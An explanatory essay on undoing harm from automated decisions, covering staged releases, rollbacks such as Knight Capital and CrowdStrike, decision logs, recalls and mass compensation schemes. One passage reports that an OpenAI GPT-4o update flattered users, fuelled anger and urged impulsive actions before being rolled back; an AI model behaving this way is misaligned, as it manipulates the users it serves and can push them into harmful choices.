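New software and new settings trigger most service failures at Google, according to *Canarying Releases*, a company guide to staged release. If the new version on trial, called the canary, gets 5 percent of requests and fails on 20 percent of them, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point. That rise could be mistaken for normal variation, so engineers have to count each version's errors separately.

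Software can make this comparison automatically. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a tool that collects measurements from both versions, runs statistical tests and gives the canary a score. Depending on the score, the tool expands the release, rejects it or refers the decision to a person. Chamley, of Google Cloud, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

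Benefit decisions are harder to test this way than web pages. Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one piece of work takes to finish. A web request takes seconds, but an appeal against a benefit decision may take a month to arrive, so a two-day trial would end before the first appeal. The two versions may also share records. If the new model wrongly writes "income too high" on a claimant's file and the old model later reads it, the error spreads to the comparison group and makes the new model look better than it is.

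It is safer to start by running the new model on copies of real cases without acting on its decisions. Nobody loses a benefit, and the invented agency could compare the model's decisions with the actual ones in 300,000 cases in a month. Claimants wouldn't receive the model's decisions and so couldn't complain about them, which is why the agency would still need a small live trial afterwards.

If a fault gets through, engineers may be able to switch off one feature and leave the rest running. The agency could turn off its automatic income check and send those cases to staff. If one case in ten needed the check, staff would receive 1,000 files a day, enough work for 50 people handling 20 files each.

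Version pinning lets a customer stay on a chosen version when updates arrive. Rollback returns everyone to an earlier version. The quickest way to roll back is to keep the old system running beside the new one and redirect work to it when needed, which takes twice the computing resources. An agency whose fallback is human decision makers would have to keep enough trained staff to take over, which costs much more than spare servers.

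### Three rollbacks

Rolling back software can make matters worse if the old version no longer suits the work it receives. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how this happened to a stockbroker on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on the old function. That function kept sending orders to the market because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete.

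Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. The technicians could have disconnected the system from the market without knowing what was wrong, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to do so.

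A benefit agency could repeat Knight's mistake by changing a form. Suppose a box that used to ask for monthly earnings now asks for one-off income. The new model reads it correctly, but if the agency goes back to the old model, it will count every one-off payment as monthly earnings. A deployer that relies on an old version as its fallback therefore has to keep testing it on current cases.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, had a good version to return to and quickly returned to it. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers went down, as Axios reported in *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). That is an average of about 109,000 computers for each minute the update was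 available, so even a short delay in detecting the fault exposed a very large number of them.

Withdrawing the update protected the computers that had not yet received it. Computers that had already crashed kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and at first people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that automated repair began on 22 July. More than 97 percent of the company's Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 percent, roughly the normal level, by 29 July. These figures make the repair look more complete than it was because they include computers that never crashed.

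Version pinning did little to protect CrowdStrike's customers from the faulty update. They could stay one or two versions behind on its main program, but the update came through a separate channel that pinning did not cover. A deployer can likewise pin its AI model and still be affected by a faulty change to the prompt, a cut-off or a data feed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for this kind of update.

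In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Automated tests had generally looked good, and people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the favourable results.

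OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A few days is fast for a service with 500 million users, the figure given in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). But the rollback only changed the answers people got from then on. It could not, for example, restore the job of anyone who had already quit on the model's advice.

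### Finding the decisions to repair

After a rollback, the agency's software works correctly again, but Ruth's record is still wrong. If the fault had wronged 3,000 of 300,000 people over thirty days, restoring the whole database from a backup made before the fault would remove the 3,000 wrong decisions, but also the other 297,000 and every change of address, birth and death recorded since the backup.

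To repair only the affected cases, the agency needs a decision log. Each entry should contain the inputs and model version needed to reproduce the decision, as well as the prompt, the rule or cut-off applied, the output and the action taken. The log must hold a copy of the inputs rather than a link to Ruth's live record, which may have changed since the decision. The cut-off matters because the same score can lead to a payment one week and a refusal the next if the cut-off changes. The action shows whether Ruth got a letter, whether her payment stopped and which other organisations were told.

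Storage is a minor obstacle. If each case took up a megabyte, a year of the agency's decisions would fill about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping so much personal information is a more serious worry, since a leak would itself harm many people.

With a log, the agency can replay past cases on a corrected version. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail system built to work this way. It recorded users' requests before they entered the system. An operator who found a fault could rewind the stored data, repair the software and replay the requests, so that users kept the legitimate work they had done since the fault began. The system could hold days or weeks of records on a single disk and slowed down only a little.

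Replay also let Brown and Patterson find conflicts between the repaired history and what people had already seen. For example, someone might have read a message that the corrected system would have blocked. Their software couldn't undo the reading, so it tracked such conflicts and tried to compensate for them.

For benefits, the agency would replay cases on a test copy and look for decisions that changed. This is less reliable with a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. Suppose reruns give a different result for 1 percent of the unaffected cases by chance. Replay would then flag about 2,970 unaffected people, nearly as many as the 3,000 the fault affected. The agency could run each case several times and have staff read the ones where the answer keeps changing.

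One wrong decision may also lead to another. Suppose Ruth applies for an emergency loan in April and the model rejects her application because her benefit has stopped. Replaying the loan decision with its original inputs would produce the same rejection, because those inputs include the error from March. The agency has to correct the March decision first, then rerun the loan decision with the corrected result.

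Many newer AI systems do not keep the records needed for rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that retain information over long periods, calls rollback "the rarest capability". If one of these systems takes an irreversible action because of a bad record, its operators usually have no defined set of decisions to repair.

### Offsetting what cannot be erased

A long database job can block other users if it locks the data it uses until it finishes. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions so that other users' work could run between them. If the job failed partway, the system would run compensating transactions to offset the completed steps. For example, if a travel company has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels both bookings.

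A compensating transaction may leave traces. The software design site Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on the record, and that a company that has posted a letter by mistake can only phone the customer and ask her to ignore it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* adds that the method has to suit the application and needs enough information to undo each step. An agency can't withdraw a notice if it has no record of who received it.

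The order of the steps also matters. arc42's *Saga Pattern* warns against sending an e-mail or paying out money early in a process, when a later step could still fail. It also describes a race in which a delayed charge arrives after its refund. In Ruth's case, a delayed notice that her benefit had stopped might reach another agency after the notice restoring it, and that agency would cut her off again.

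### Undo for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by operating other software, so one that handled benefit claims might edit records, send letters and make payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that engineers can always return an agent's own information to an earlier state by deleting the later text, but can only partly do the same for the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's information and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them. This should help with a spoiled file, but it cannot recall a letter that has already been posted.

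Agents are also much worse at recovering from a fault than at doing the task normally. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each test twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, an action such as a payment succeeded but the confirmation never reached the agent. Agents completed 83.5 percent of the 2,880 normal runs. When the fault was added to the tasks they had completed normally, they succeeded 46.7 percent of the time.

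Agents that retried duplicated the action in 53 percent of runs. Giving each request a unique label, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, reduced this only to 45 percent, because most receiving systems ignored the labels. On the three tasks where the systems checked the labels, the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. The main study used two small, older Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal work and recovery in commercial models. A better model may handle the uncertainty more carefully, but it still needs a way to find out whether the first payment went through.

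This matters for mass repair even if no AI agent is involved. If the agency's payment system crashed halfway through sending arrears to 3,000 people, rerunning the whole batch could pay half of them twice. At $800 each, the agency would overpay by $1.2 million and then have to ask people it had already wronged to return the money.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents can use by how reversible their effects are. It labels 115 as irreversible, 21 percent of all the tools but 57 percent of those that change anything. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and nearly all the others classed the tool as harder to reverse.

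Their experiments are more convincing. In eight tests, an agent changed a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers restored the original from a saved copy. This erased the later edit every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's change in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the software left the decision to a person.

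Waghmare and Sufi say that full restoration is possible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the party restoring it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A benefit agency can meet the first condition with a good log, and it may have the authority to reopen its own decisions. But it will usually fail the third condition as soon as it stops a payment.

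### What stays wrong after the database is right

Suppose the agency restores Ruth's benefit after four weeks and pays her the missing $800. Her case now looks fully repaired in the agency's database, but she is already $500 behind on her rent, a lender has reported a missed payment to a credit bureau, and the agency's system has sent the city housing office a notice that her benefit has ended.

The $800 covers the rent and leaves $300 for the late fee and the interest on what she borrowed. If her landlord has already gone to court to evict her, paying what she owes may not end the case, and the agency has no power to withdraw it.

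Her credit record accurately shows that she missed the payment, so the lender may see nothing to correct. The agency could write to explain that it caused the missed payment and ask the lender to withdraw the report, but the lender might refuse. Meanwhile, another company might turn her down for a flat because its model used the report.

When an agency sends a housing office a notice based on a mistaken decision, the office may cut the person's rent subsidy. Sending a correction isn't enough, because the office has to find its own decision, reverse it and pay the arrears. If the mistake affected 3,000 people and the agency sent notices about each of them to two organisations, it would have 6,000 corrections to follow up. The agency might correct its own records as a batch in an afternoon, while the other organisations would have to reopen their files one at a time.

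### How long a decision stays reversible

The time the agency has to correct an error depends mostly on what other people do next. It can fully reverse a decision to stop a benefit until the payment is due, and almost fully until the claimant misses a bill. A lender can reverse a mortgage refusal until the seller finds another buyer. An insurer can approve treatment it wrongly refused, but the approval may come too late if the patient has got worse. Correcting a wrongly granted benefit also has a time limit, because repayment may harm a family that has spent the money in good faith.

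A deployer has longer to cancel wrong decisions if it waits before acting on them. Suppose an agency's model makes 100 wrong decisions a day to stop someone's benefits, and each decision takes effect after 14 days. If the agency finds the fault on day 30, it can cancel the 1,400 pending decisions before those people lose a payment, but the other 1,600 have already taken effect. If it finds the fault after ten days, all 1,000 decisions are still pending, and it has four days before the first takes effect.

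At $200 a week, a two-week wait would cost the agency an extra $400 for each person whose benefit it was right to stop. The agency would also have to hold back its notices to other organisations, or the housing office might act before the agency did. Waiting would make wrongful refusals worse, because the applicant has no existing payment to continue. The agency could pay a provisional benefit while staff checked the refusal, at the risk of paying people who don't qualify.

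An extended version of the drill with planted faults could test whether the agency would manage the repair in those four days. The tester would connect the test copy to dummy versions of the bank, the housing office and the credit bureau, run it for a simulated month, and enter ordinary changes, such as new addresses, for some of the people affected during that month. The agency's staff would then have to stop the fault, find the victims and repair their cases.

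The tester would check that each victim had the right decision and amount of money, that the new addresses were still on record, and that every dummy organisation had received and processed a correction. The tester should also interrupt the arrears payments halfway through to see whether anyone gets paid twice. To avoid Knight's mistake, the staff should have to return to the old version and run it on current claims.

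The copy has to be completely separate from the live system. Knight ran a weekend recovery test in October 2011, ten months before its disaster. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC.

Dummy organisations will cooperate more readily than real ones. A rehearsal can show that the agency sends the housing office a correction, but not that the real office would act on it within a week. To get that assurance, the agency would have to include the office in the exercise or agree a deadline with it beforehand.

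Some consequences will remain beyond the agency's control. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that when someone asks an AI agent to undo its work, the screen should first show which effects the agent can't automatically offset. A deployer could be required to produce a similar list before launch, with each action it cannot reverse and how long it would wait before taking it. For Ruth, the list would include the notice to the housing office, which the agency could delay for two weeks, and the missed rent, for which it would need money and the legal power to compensate her.

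## What product recalls show about reaching everyone affected

An agency can correct its records and still leave people like Ruth without their money, because it may have an old address for them or need them to fill in a form. Carmakers have a similar problem when they recall defective cars, and in the United States they must report how many they have fixed.

### How a recall works

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve cars before manufacturers build them. It can order a recall or encourage the manufacturer to start one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Manufacturers must also recall cars when they find a safety defect themselves.

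NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains how a vehicle recall works. The manufacturer files a report that identifies the affected vehicles, describes the defect and gives its plan for a free remedy. It must write to the owners by first-class mail within 60 days. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and writes again when it is. It then reports how many vehicles it has remedied, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. NHTSA can demand more letters, but it can't make owners bring in their cars.

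The agency calculates the completion rate as

*C = F / (N − U)*,

where *F* is the number of vehicles fixed or inspected and found not to need fixing, *N* is the number recalled, and *U* is the number exported, stolen, scrapped or unavailable for some other legitimate reason.

Recalls by major manufacturers between 2010 and 2022 had a completion rate of 61 percent by the fifth quarterly report, with a low of 52 percent in 2015 and a high of 69 percent in 2022. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8 percent for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022.

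Manufacturers fix a much higher share of recalled cars up to three years old, around 87 percent. Their owners usually still go to the manufacturer's dealers for servicing, and the dealers know how to contact them. Speed seems to matter too. When manufacturers offered a remedy within 60 days, they fixed roughly 80 percent of the vehicles, compared with about 50 percent when the remedy took a year. These are raw averages, though, and some of the delayed recalls also involved many old cars, so the delay may not explain the whole gap.

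### The last Takata owners

The largest US car recall concerns airbags made by Takata. Years of heat and humidity can make their inflators explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States.

Repairs in the Takata airbag recall started slowly, partly because there weren't enough replacement parts. By November 2014, carmakers had fixed about 6 percent of almost 8 million cars, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. *Takata Recall Update*, a Cars.com article, reported that 22.5 percent of 23.4 million airbags had been repaired by October 2015. Two years later, 36 percent of 31.5 million vehicles had new inflators, according to Claims Journal (2017). By January 2020, carmakers had repaired 36 million airbags, or 69 percent of the total, and had about 15.9 million left, based on figures from Axios (2020). These figures give only a rough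 idea of progress because some count cars and others airbags, and the recall kept growing.

Twelve years after the 2014 recall, more than 4.8 million vehicles on the road still had the old inflators, according to Carfax data reported by DealershipGuy, a trade publication.

NHTSA's 2026 report explains why the remaining owners are hard to reach. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its letters. Other owners got a letter but took it for a scam or a sales pitch, or thought the only risk was that the airbag might not inflate. The repair is free, but an owner may have to miss a day's work to get it, and in a 2018 survey 40 percent gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting it done.

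Carmakers got more recalled cars repaired when they had help from organisations that owners trusted or that had newer contact details. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times the repair rate of the manufacturers' notices alone. In Virginia, e-mails to about 37,000 toll account holders led to completion rates eight to ten times higher than those of other methods. Sending mechanics to people's homes and using blunt words like "kill" and "explode" also helped.

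Some carmakers told owners to stop driving the most dangerous cars. The repair rate for one such group, 2006 Ford Rangers, rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent that October, NHTSA reported. The warning probably helped, but carmakers were also giving these cars priority for parts, so the warning may not explain the whole increase.

Persuasion does not get every recalled car repaired, and some countries compel owners to act. Germany withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall. On 1 December 2026 the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata victims asked US states to make the recall repair a condition of renewing a registration or transferring ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

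### Toasters and toys

Recalls of cheaper products reach far fewer people. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate that only 6 to 10 percent of recalled consumer products are returned or discarded. According to WHIO, the American nonprofit Kids In Danger found that 22 percent of children's products recalled in 2022 had been returned, repaired or destroyed. That figure is based on incomplete records. The group requested 96 recall files from the regulator, and only 34 came back with enough data, according to its *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024).

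The *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) from the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), gives a much higher overall correction rate of 65 percent in 865 closed cases, but this includes products that manufacturers and shops still had in stock. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 toasters, 600 of them unsold. If it retrieves all 600 and customers return 40 of the other 400, its correction rate is 64 percent, although customers returned only one in ten of the toasters sold.

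Low return rates can also make a recall look less effective than it was. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* points out that people may throw a cheap product away without asking for a refund. They are then safe, but the correction rate doesn't count them.

Car owners are easier to identify than toaster buyers because cars have identification numbers and registered owners, while shops often don't know who bought a toaster. Buyers who do hear about a recall may also decide that the refund on a cheap product isn't worth the trip. A benefit claimant is as easy to identify as a car owner, but if the agency owes her $20 and asks for a four-page form, she may likewise decide not to claim the money.

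### Fixes that need nothing from the owner

Many modern cars can download a repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla had fixed 89.7 percent of them by the first quarterly report and 98.8 percent by the eighth, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Tesla's physical repairs went more slowly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) shows that, after eight quarterly reports, Tesla had fixed 74 percent of the cars recalled for loose seat frames. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) gives a figure of 87 percent for a seat belt recall. Tesla was dealing with its own customers in all three recalls, so delivering the fix by download probably made much of the difference.

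Robotaxis are easier still, because the operator owns the cars. In September 2025 Waymo gave its fleet new software that could make a car stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after finishing the updates, and had no owners to notify.

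Waymo's software fix for illegally passing school buses may not have worked, even though the recall looks perfect. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed.

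The inquiry could still clear Waymo. The faulty software was on the road for about two months and the new software for almost a year, so there could be more incidents after the fix even if each car had become safer. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The 100 percent completion rate can't show whether that is true, because it measures only how many cars received the update.

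The remedy may also be temporary. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April all of them had received an interim update that restricted where and when they drove in bad weather, but Waymo was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

When vehicles share software, a fault and its fix both reach all of them. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

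### From cars to decisions

A deployer usually knows whom it made decisions about, and a benefit agency often has their bank details as well. The agency can then pay Ruth her $800 without her having to do anything, which is the closest it can get to fixing a recalled product by download. New Zealand's ministry paid people this way when it restored the winter payments.

People who have left the system or never got in are harder to reach. A refused applicant has no regular payment to restart, and the agency has had no reason to keep her address up to date. If a tenth of refused applicants move each year, 19 percent of the addresses will be wrong after two years and 47 percent after six. The earliest victims of the Dutch wage errors waited about six years for repairs to begin.

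The letter may also fail to persuade a refused applicant. Unlike a car owner, who knows that she owns the car, the applicant may not know that a model assessed her, or may have assumed that it was right. If the agency once cut her off by mistake, she may ignore its offer of money or suspect a trick. The Takata recall suggests sending the news through somebody she trusts, such as a legal aid office. But the Takata letters warned people about something that could kill them, and a letter about a few weeks of unpaid benefits might get a weaker response even from a trusted sender.

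The analogy with software recalls does not hold for decisions already made. Waymo's recall required only an update meant to change how its cars behaved around school buses in the future. If a benefit agency installed a corrected model everywhere and reported this as a completed recall, it could claim a completion rate of 100 percent without having repaired any past decision.

Even a successful car recall doesn't compensate anyone the defect has already injured. Takata's victims have a separate fund for that.

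### A completion rate for people

A regulator could still borrow the completion rate, provided it counted people and set the date in advance. The measure would be

*people fully remedied by the date / people affected*.

A person's case would count as repaired only when she had the right decision and all the money she was owed, not when the deployer sent her a letter.

It is harder to count the people affected by an error than the cars with a particular part. Suppose the invented agency's fault wronged 3,000 people, but its search finds only 2,700. It can't reach 200 of those and has paid 2,000 by the deadline. If it left out the people it couldn't reach, as NHTSA's formula leaves out unavailable cars, it would report paying 2,000 out of 2,500, or 80 percent, when it had paid only 67 percent of the people it wronged. The regulator should therefore keep unreachable people in the total and have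 somebody look for victims the search missed.

That check is feasible, though not very precise. If the search had cleared about 291,000 files, 300 of them wrongly, inspectors would have to read about 2,900 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding even one mistake. Fifty people could do that in three days. Estimating how many mistakes remained would require reading many more files.

The regulator would need access to payment records too, because otherwise it would have to take the deployer's word for how many people it had paid. NHTSA says it can't verify the repair figures manufacturers send it. The regulator should also recheck some of the corrected decisions, since a deployer could reach everyone with the wrong remedy.

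An overall rate can be high even when the people who are hardest to reach get nothing. If 2,700 of the 3,000 still received benefits and the other 300 were refused applicants, the agency could reach 90 percent by paying everyone in the first group and no one in the second. NHTSA has a similar difficulty with old cars, because manufacturers report one total for each recall, not broken down by vehicle age. A deployer should have to report refused applicants and former claimants separately.

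NHTSA compares recalls at the fifth quarterly report, which is far too late for somebody who can't pay her rent. A regulator could ask for one figure after 30 days, showing how quickly the deployer helped the people it could easily reach, and another after a year, showing how many of the rest it found. Before launch, the deployer could write to a few hundred people it had refused two years earlier, ask them to confirm they got the letter, and publish how many replied.

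## What mass claims show about compensation

Once the agency has found Ruth and paid her arrears, it still has to decide what it owes her for the late fee, the interest and the prescription she went without. The other 2,999 people have losses too. If all 3,000 sued and each trial took two days, a judge who sat 200 days a year would need 30 years to hear them all. Most would have lost too little to make suing worthwhile.

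Courts and regulators have faced the same problem with far larger groups of victims, and have found several ways around it.

### Replacing the trial

In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, explains that the judge must first find that the questions class members share outweigh those that differ between them. Most class actions settle before trial. In a consolidation, each person keeps her own lawsuit, but one judge handles them all and may try a few typical ones to show both sides what the rest are worth.

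In 1990 a federal judge in Texas had 2,298 asbestos cases, which would have taken him about six and a half years to try at 30 a month. He arranged trials for 160 of them and planned to use the average awards to set damages for the others. An appeals court rejected this in 1998 because the defendants had a right to have a jury decide the damages in each case.

Other methods mostly avoid trials. A bankrupt company can put assets into a trust that pays victims amounts set by a table. A solvent company can fund a claims facility run by an outside administrator. A regulator can order a whole industry to pay its customers according to a formula.

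### Accuracy against speed

Suppose the agency's fault cost 2,000 people $300 each beyond their arrears, 900 people $1,000 each, and 100 people, who were evicted or fell ill, $12,000 each. The losses total $2.7 million, an average of $900 per person. If individual assessment cost $600 per file, assessing all 3,000 people would cost another $1.8 million. If fifty assessors each needed two days per file, the last person would wait almost six months.

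A flat payment gives everyone in a class of victims the same sum, whatever each of them lost. The Dutch government paid a flat €30,000 to parents it had wronged over childcare benefits. If the agency sent everyone $900, it could finish within weeks, spend very little on administration and pay out the right total. But 2,000 people would each get $600 too much, and the 100 worst hit would each get $900 for a loss of $12,000.

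A payment table is more precise. The agency could sort people by something it already knows, such as how many weeks they went without their benefit, and pay each group a different amount. This helps only if that fact predicts the loss well. Two people who each missed four payments would get the same sum even if only one was evicted.

The agency could instead send everyone $900 and let anyone who had lost more ask for an assessment. If 300 people applied and only the 100 worst hit succeeded, the agency would pay those 100 another $1.11 million and spend $180,000 on assessments. Its total bill would be about $4 million, compared with $4.5 million if it assessed everyone. Although this scheme overpays 2,000 people, it is cheaper as long as an assessment costs more than about $410. A language model that read rent statements and overdraft notices might bring the cost below that, but its own errors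 might be correlated too.

Sending everyone only $300 looks even cheaper. It would cost $3.3 million if all 1,000 people with larger losses applied for an assessment, but evidence from mass claims suggests that most would not.

### Asbestos and the Gulf oil spill

These sums can be paid only if the agency has the money. Many American companies that made or sold asbestos could not pay their claims and went bankrupt. The trusts set up to compensate their victims had paid about 3.3 million claims, worth $17.5 billion, by the end of 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office. The number of victims is smaller, because one person may claim from several trusts. Lawsuits had been an expensive way to compensate these people. RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that claimants had received only 42 cents of every dollar that companies and their insurers spent on asbestos litigation.

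Johns-Manville's trust opened in 1988 and at first paid claims in full. Its planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but more than that arrived within a few years, and the trust stopped payments in 1990. When payments resumed in 1995, claimants got 10 percent of their claims' listed value. The trust cut this to 5 percent in 2001. A trust sets its payment percentage by dividing its assets by the value of all the claims it expects, including those from people who are not yet ill. At 5 percent, someone with mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, received $17,500 for a claim with a listed value of $350,000.

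Asbestos can take forty years to make a person ill, whereas an agency that has stopped a fault can start counting its victims immediately. A small lender that had wronged thousands of applicants could still run short of money. It would then have to estimate the total it owes before paying anyone in full, because otherwise the people who claimed first would use up money owed to the rest. Some industries guard against such shortfalls by requiring bonds or funds before an activity starts.

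BP, which had plenty of money, committed $20 billion after its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, and appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to run a claims facility. The facility opened in August and by the end of the year had made about $2.5 billion in emergency payments to roughly 170,000 people and businesses. In around eighteen months it handled more than a million claims and paid $6.2 billion to 220,000 claimants. BP paid Feinberg's firm $850,000 a month at first and later $1.25 million, excluding the facility's other running costs.

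Part of the speed came from a flat payment. Individuals who had received emergency money could take another $5,000, and businesses another $25,000, without further paperwork if they gave up the right to sue. More than 100,000 accepted, some of them probably before they knew how much they would lose. An outside audit later found about 7,300 claimants whom the facility had wrongly refused or underpaid, and they got another $64 million.

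A court-supervised settlement replaced the facility in 2012 and used formulas for business losses. Some firms could qualify by showing that their income had fallen after the spill and then recovered, without other evidence that the oil was the cause. BP objected that it was paying for fictitious losses, but the courts held it to the formula it had agreed to. BP first estimated the cost at $7.8 billion and later had to raise that estimate by several billion.

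### Two banking scandals

In 2011 US bank regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, in the Independent Foreclosure Review. More than four million borrowers were eligible, and about 500,000 asked for a review. The consultants had to check each file against federal and state law and work out what harm any error had done. By January 2013 they had earned nearly $2 billion, and no borrower had received any compensation. The fees come to almost $4,000 for each borrower who asked for a review, although they also covered preparation and files the consultants sampled themselves.

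The regulators then ended the review at most of the companies. They grouped about 4.2 million borrowers by facts such as how far the foreclosure had gone and whether the borrower had asked for a review, and paid them between $300 and $125,000 each, about $3.6 billion in total. The first cheques went out in April 2013, three months after the change of plan. Since nobody had finished checking the files, a family that lost its home through a bank's mistake could get the same amount as one whose foreclosure was correct.

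British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance (PPI), which was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many customers could never have claimed on the policies they bought. The banks assessed complaints individually, and between January 2011 and the end of 2019 they and other sellers paid out £38.3 billion in compensation.

Customers generally had to complain to get PPI compensation, and the bank then had to judge how it had sold a policy, sometimes more than ten years earlier. More than two million people took their disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Claims companies charged for work that customers could have done themselves for free, and by November 2015 they had taken between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the compensation, according to the National Audit Office.

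Letting each bank judge its own sales also caused problems. In 2015 the regulator fined Lloyds £117 million for mishandling complaints. Its complaint handlers had assumed that the bank's sales process was sound, much as the Post Office had assumed that Horizon was.

### A formula with a mistake in it

In its next scandal, over car loans, Britain chose to compensate customers by formula. Lenders had paid car dealers commission for arranging loans without properly telling the customers, and some had let dealers earn more by charging a higher interest rate. About the scheme's scale, 12.1 million agreements qualify, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's announcement confirming it (FCA, 2026). The regulator expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion in compensation if three-quarters of eligible customers take part, and to spend another £1.6 billion running the scheme, or about 21 pence per pound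 of compensation. It estimates that dealing with the complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more.

Most customers would get the average of the commission and their estimated loss, plus interest. If the dealer received £1,000 in commission and the estimated loss was £600, the customer would get £800 before interest. Caps would reduce the payment in about a third of these cases. About 90,000 of the worst-treated customers would get the whole commission back. The scheme excludes the largest 0.5 percent of loans, which lenders and the ombudsman would handle individually.

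When records are missing, compensation for millions of people can depend on one informed guess. For agreements from April 2014 onwards, the estimated loss depends on a 17 percent adjustment to the interest rate, or roughly 1.7 percentage points on a loan at 10 percent. Lenders had few records of older loans, so the FCA chose 21 percent for these rather than delay payments to look for more data. That figure is about halfway between 17 percent and the adjustment that would on average return the full commission, and it adds £31 to the average payment on an older loan.

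Nobody has yet had to pay under the scheme. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, challenged it, and in July the Upper Tribunal suspended the duty to calculate and pay compensation, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026). Lenders accuse the regulator of starting from the result it wanted, Norman's *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders* (2026) reports. The tribunal postponed the hearing so that experts could give evidence and the regulator would have to explain its calculations, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*. The hearing will now run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to Wraight's *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (2026). The regulator expects payments to begin in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals. A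 revised scheme could delay them until 2028 or later.

While preparing its defence, the regulator found that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17 percent figure (Business Quarter, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*, 2026). Wraight's *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (2026) reports that the correction should move the figure by less than one percentage point and the average payment by less than £10. Even if that payment change applied to all 12.1 million agreements, the total effect would be below £121 million.

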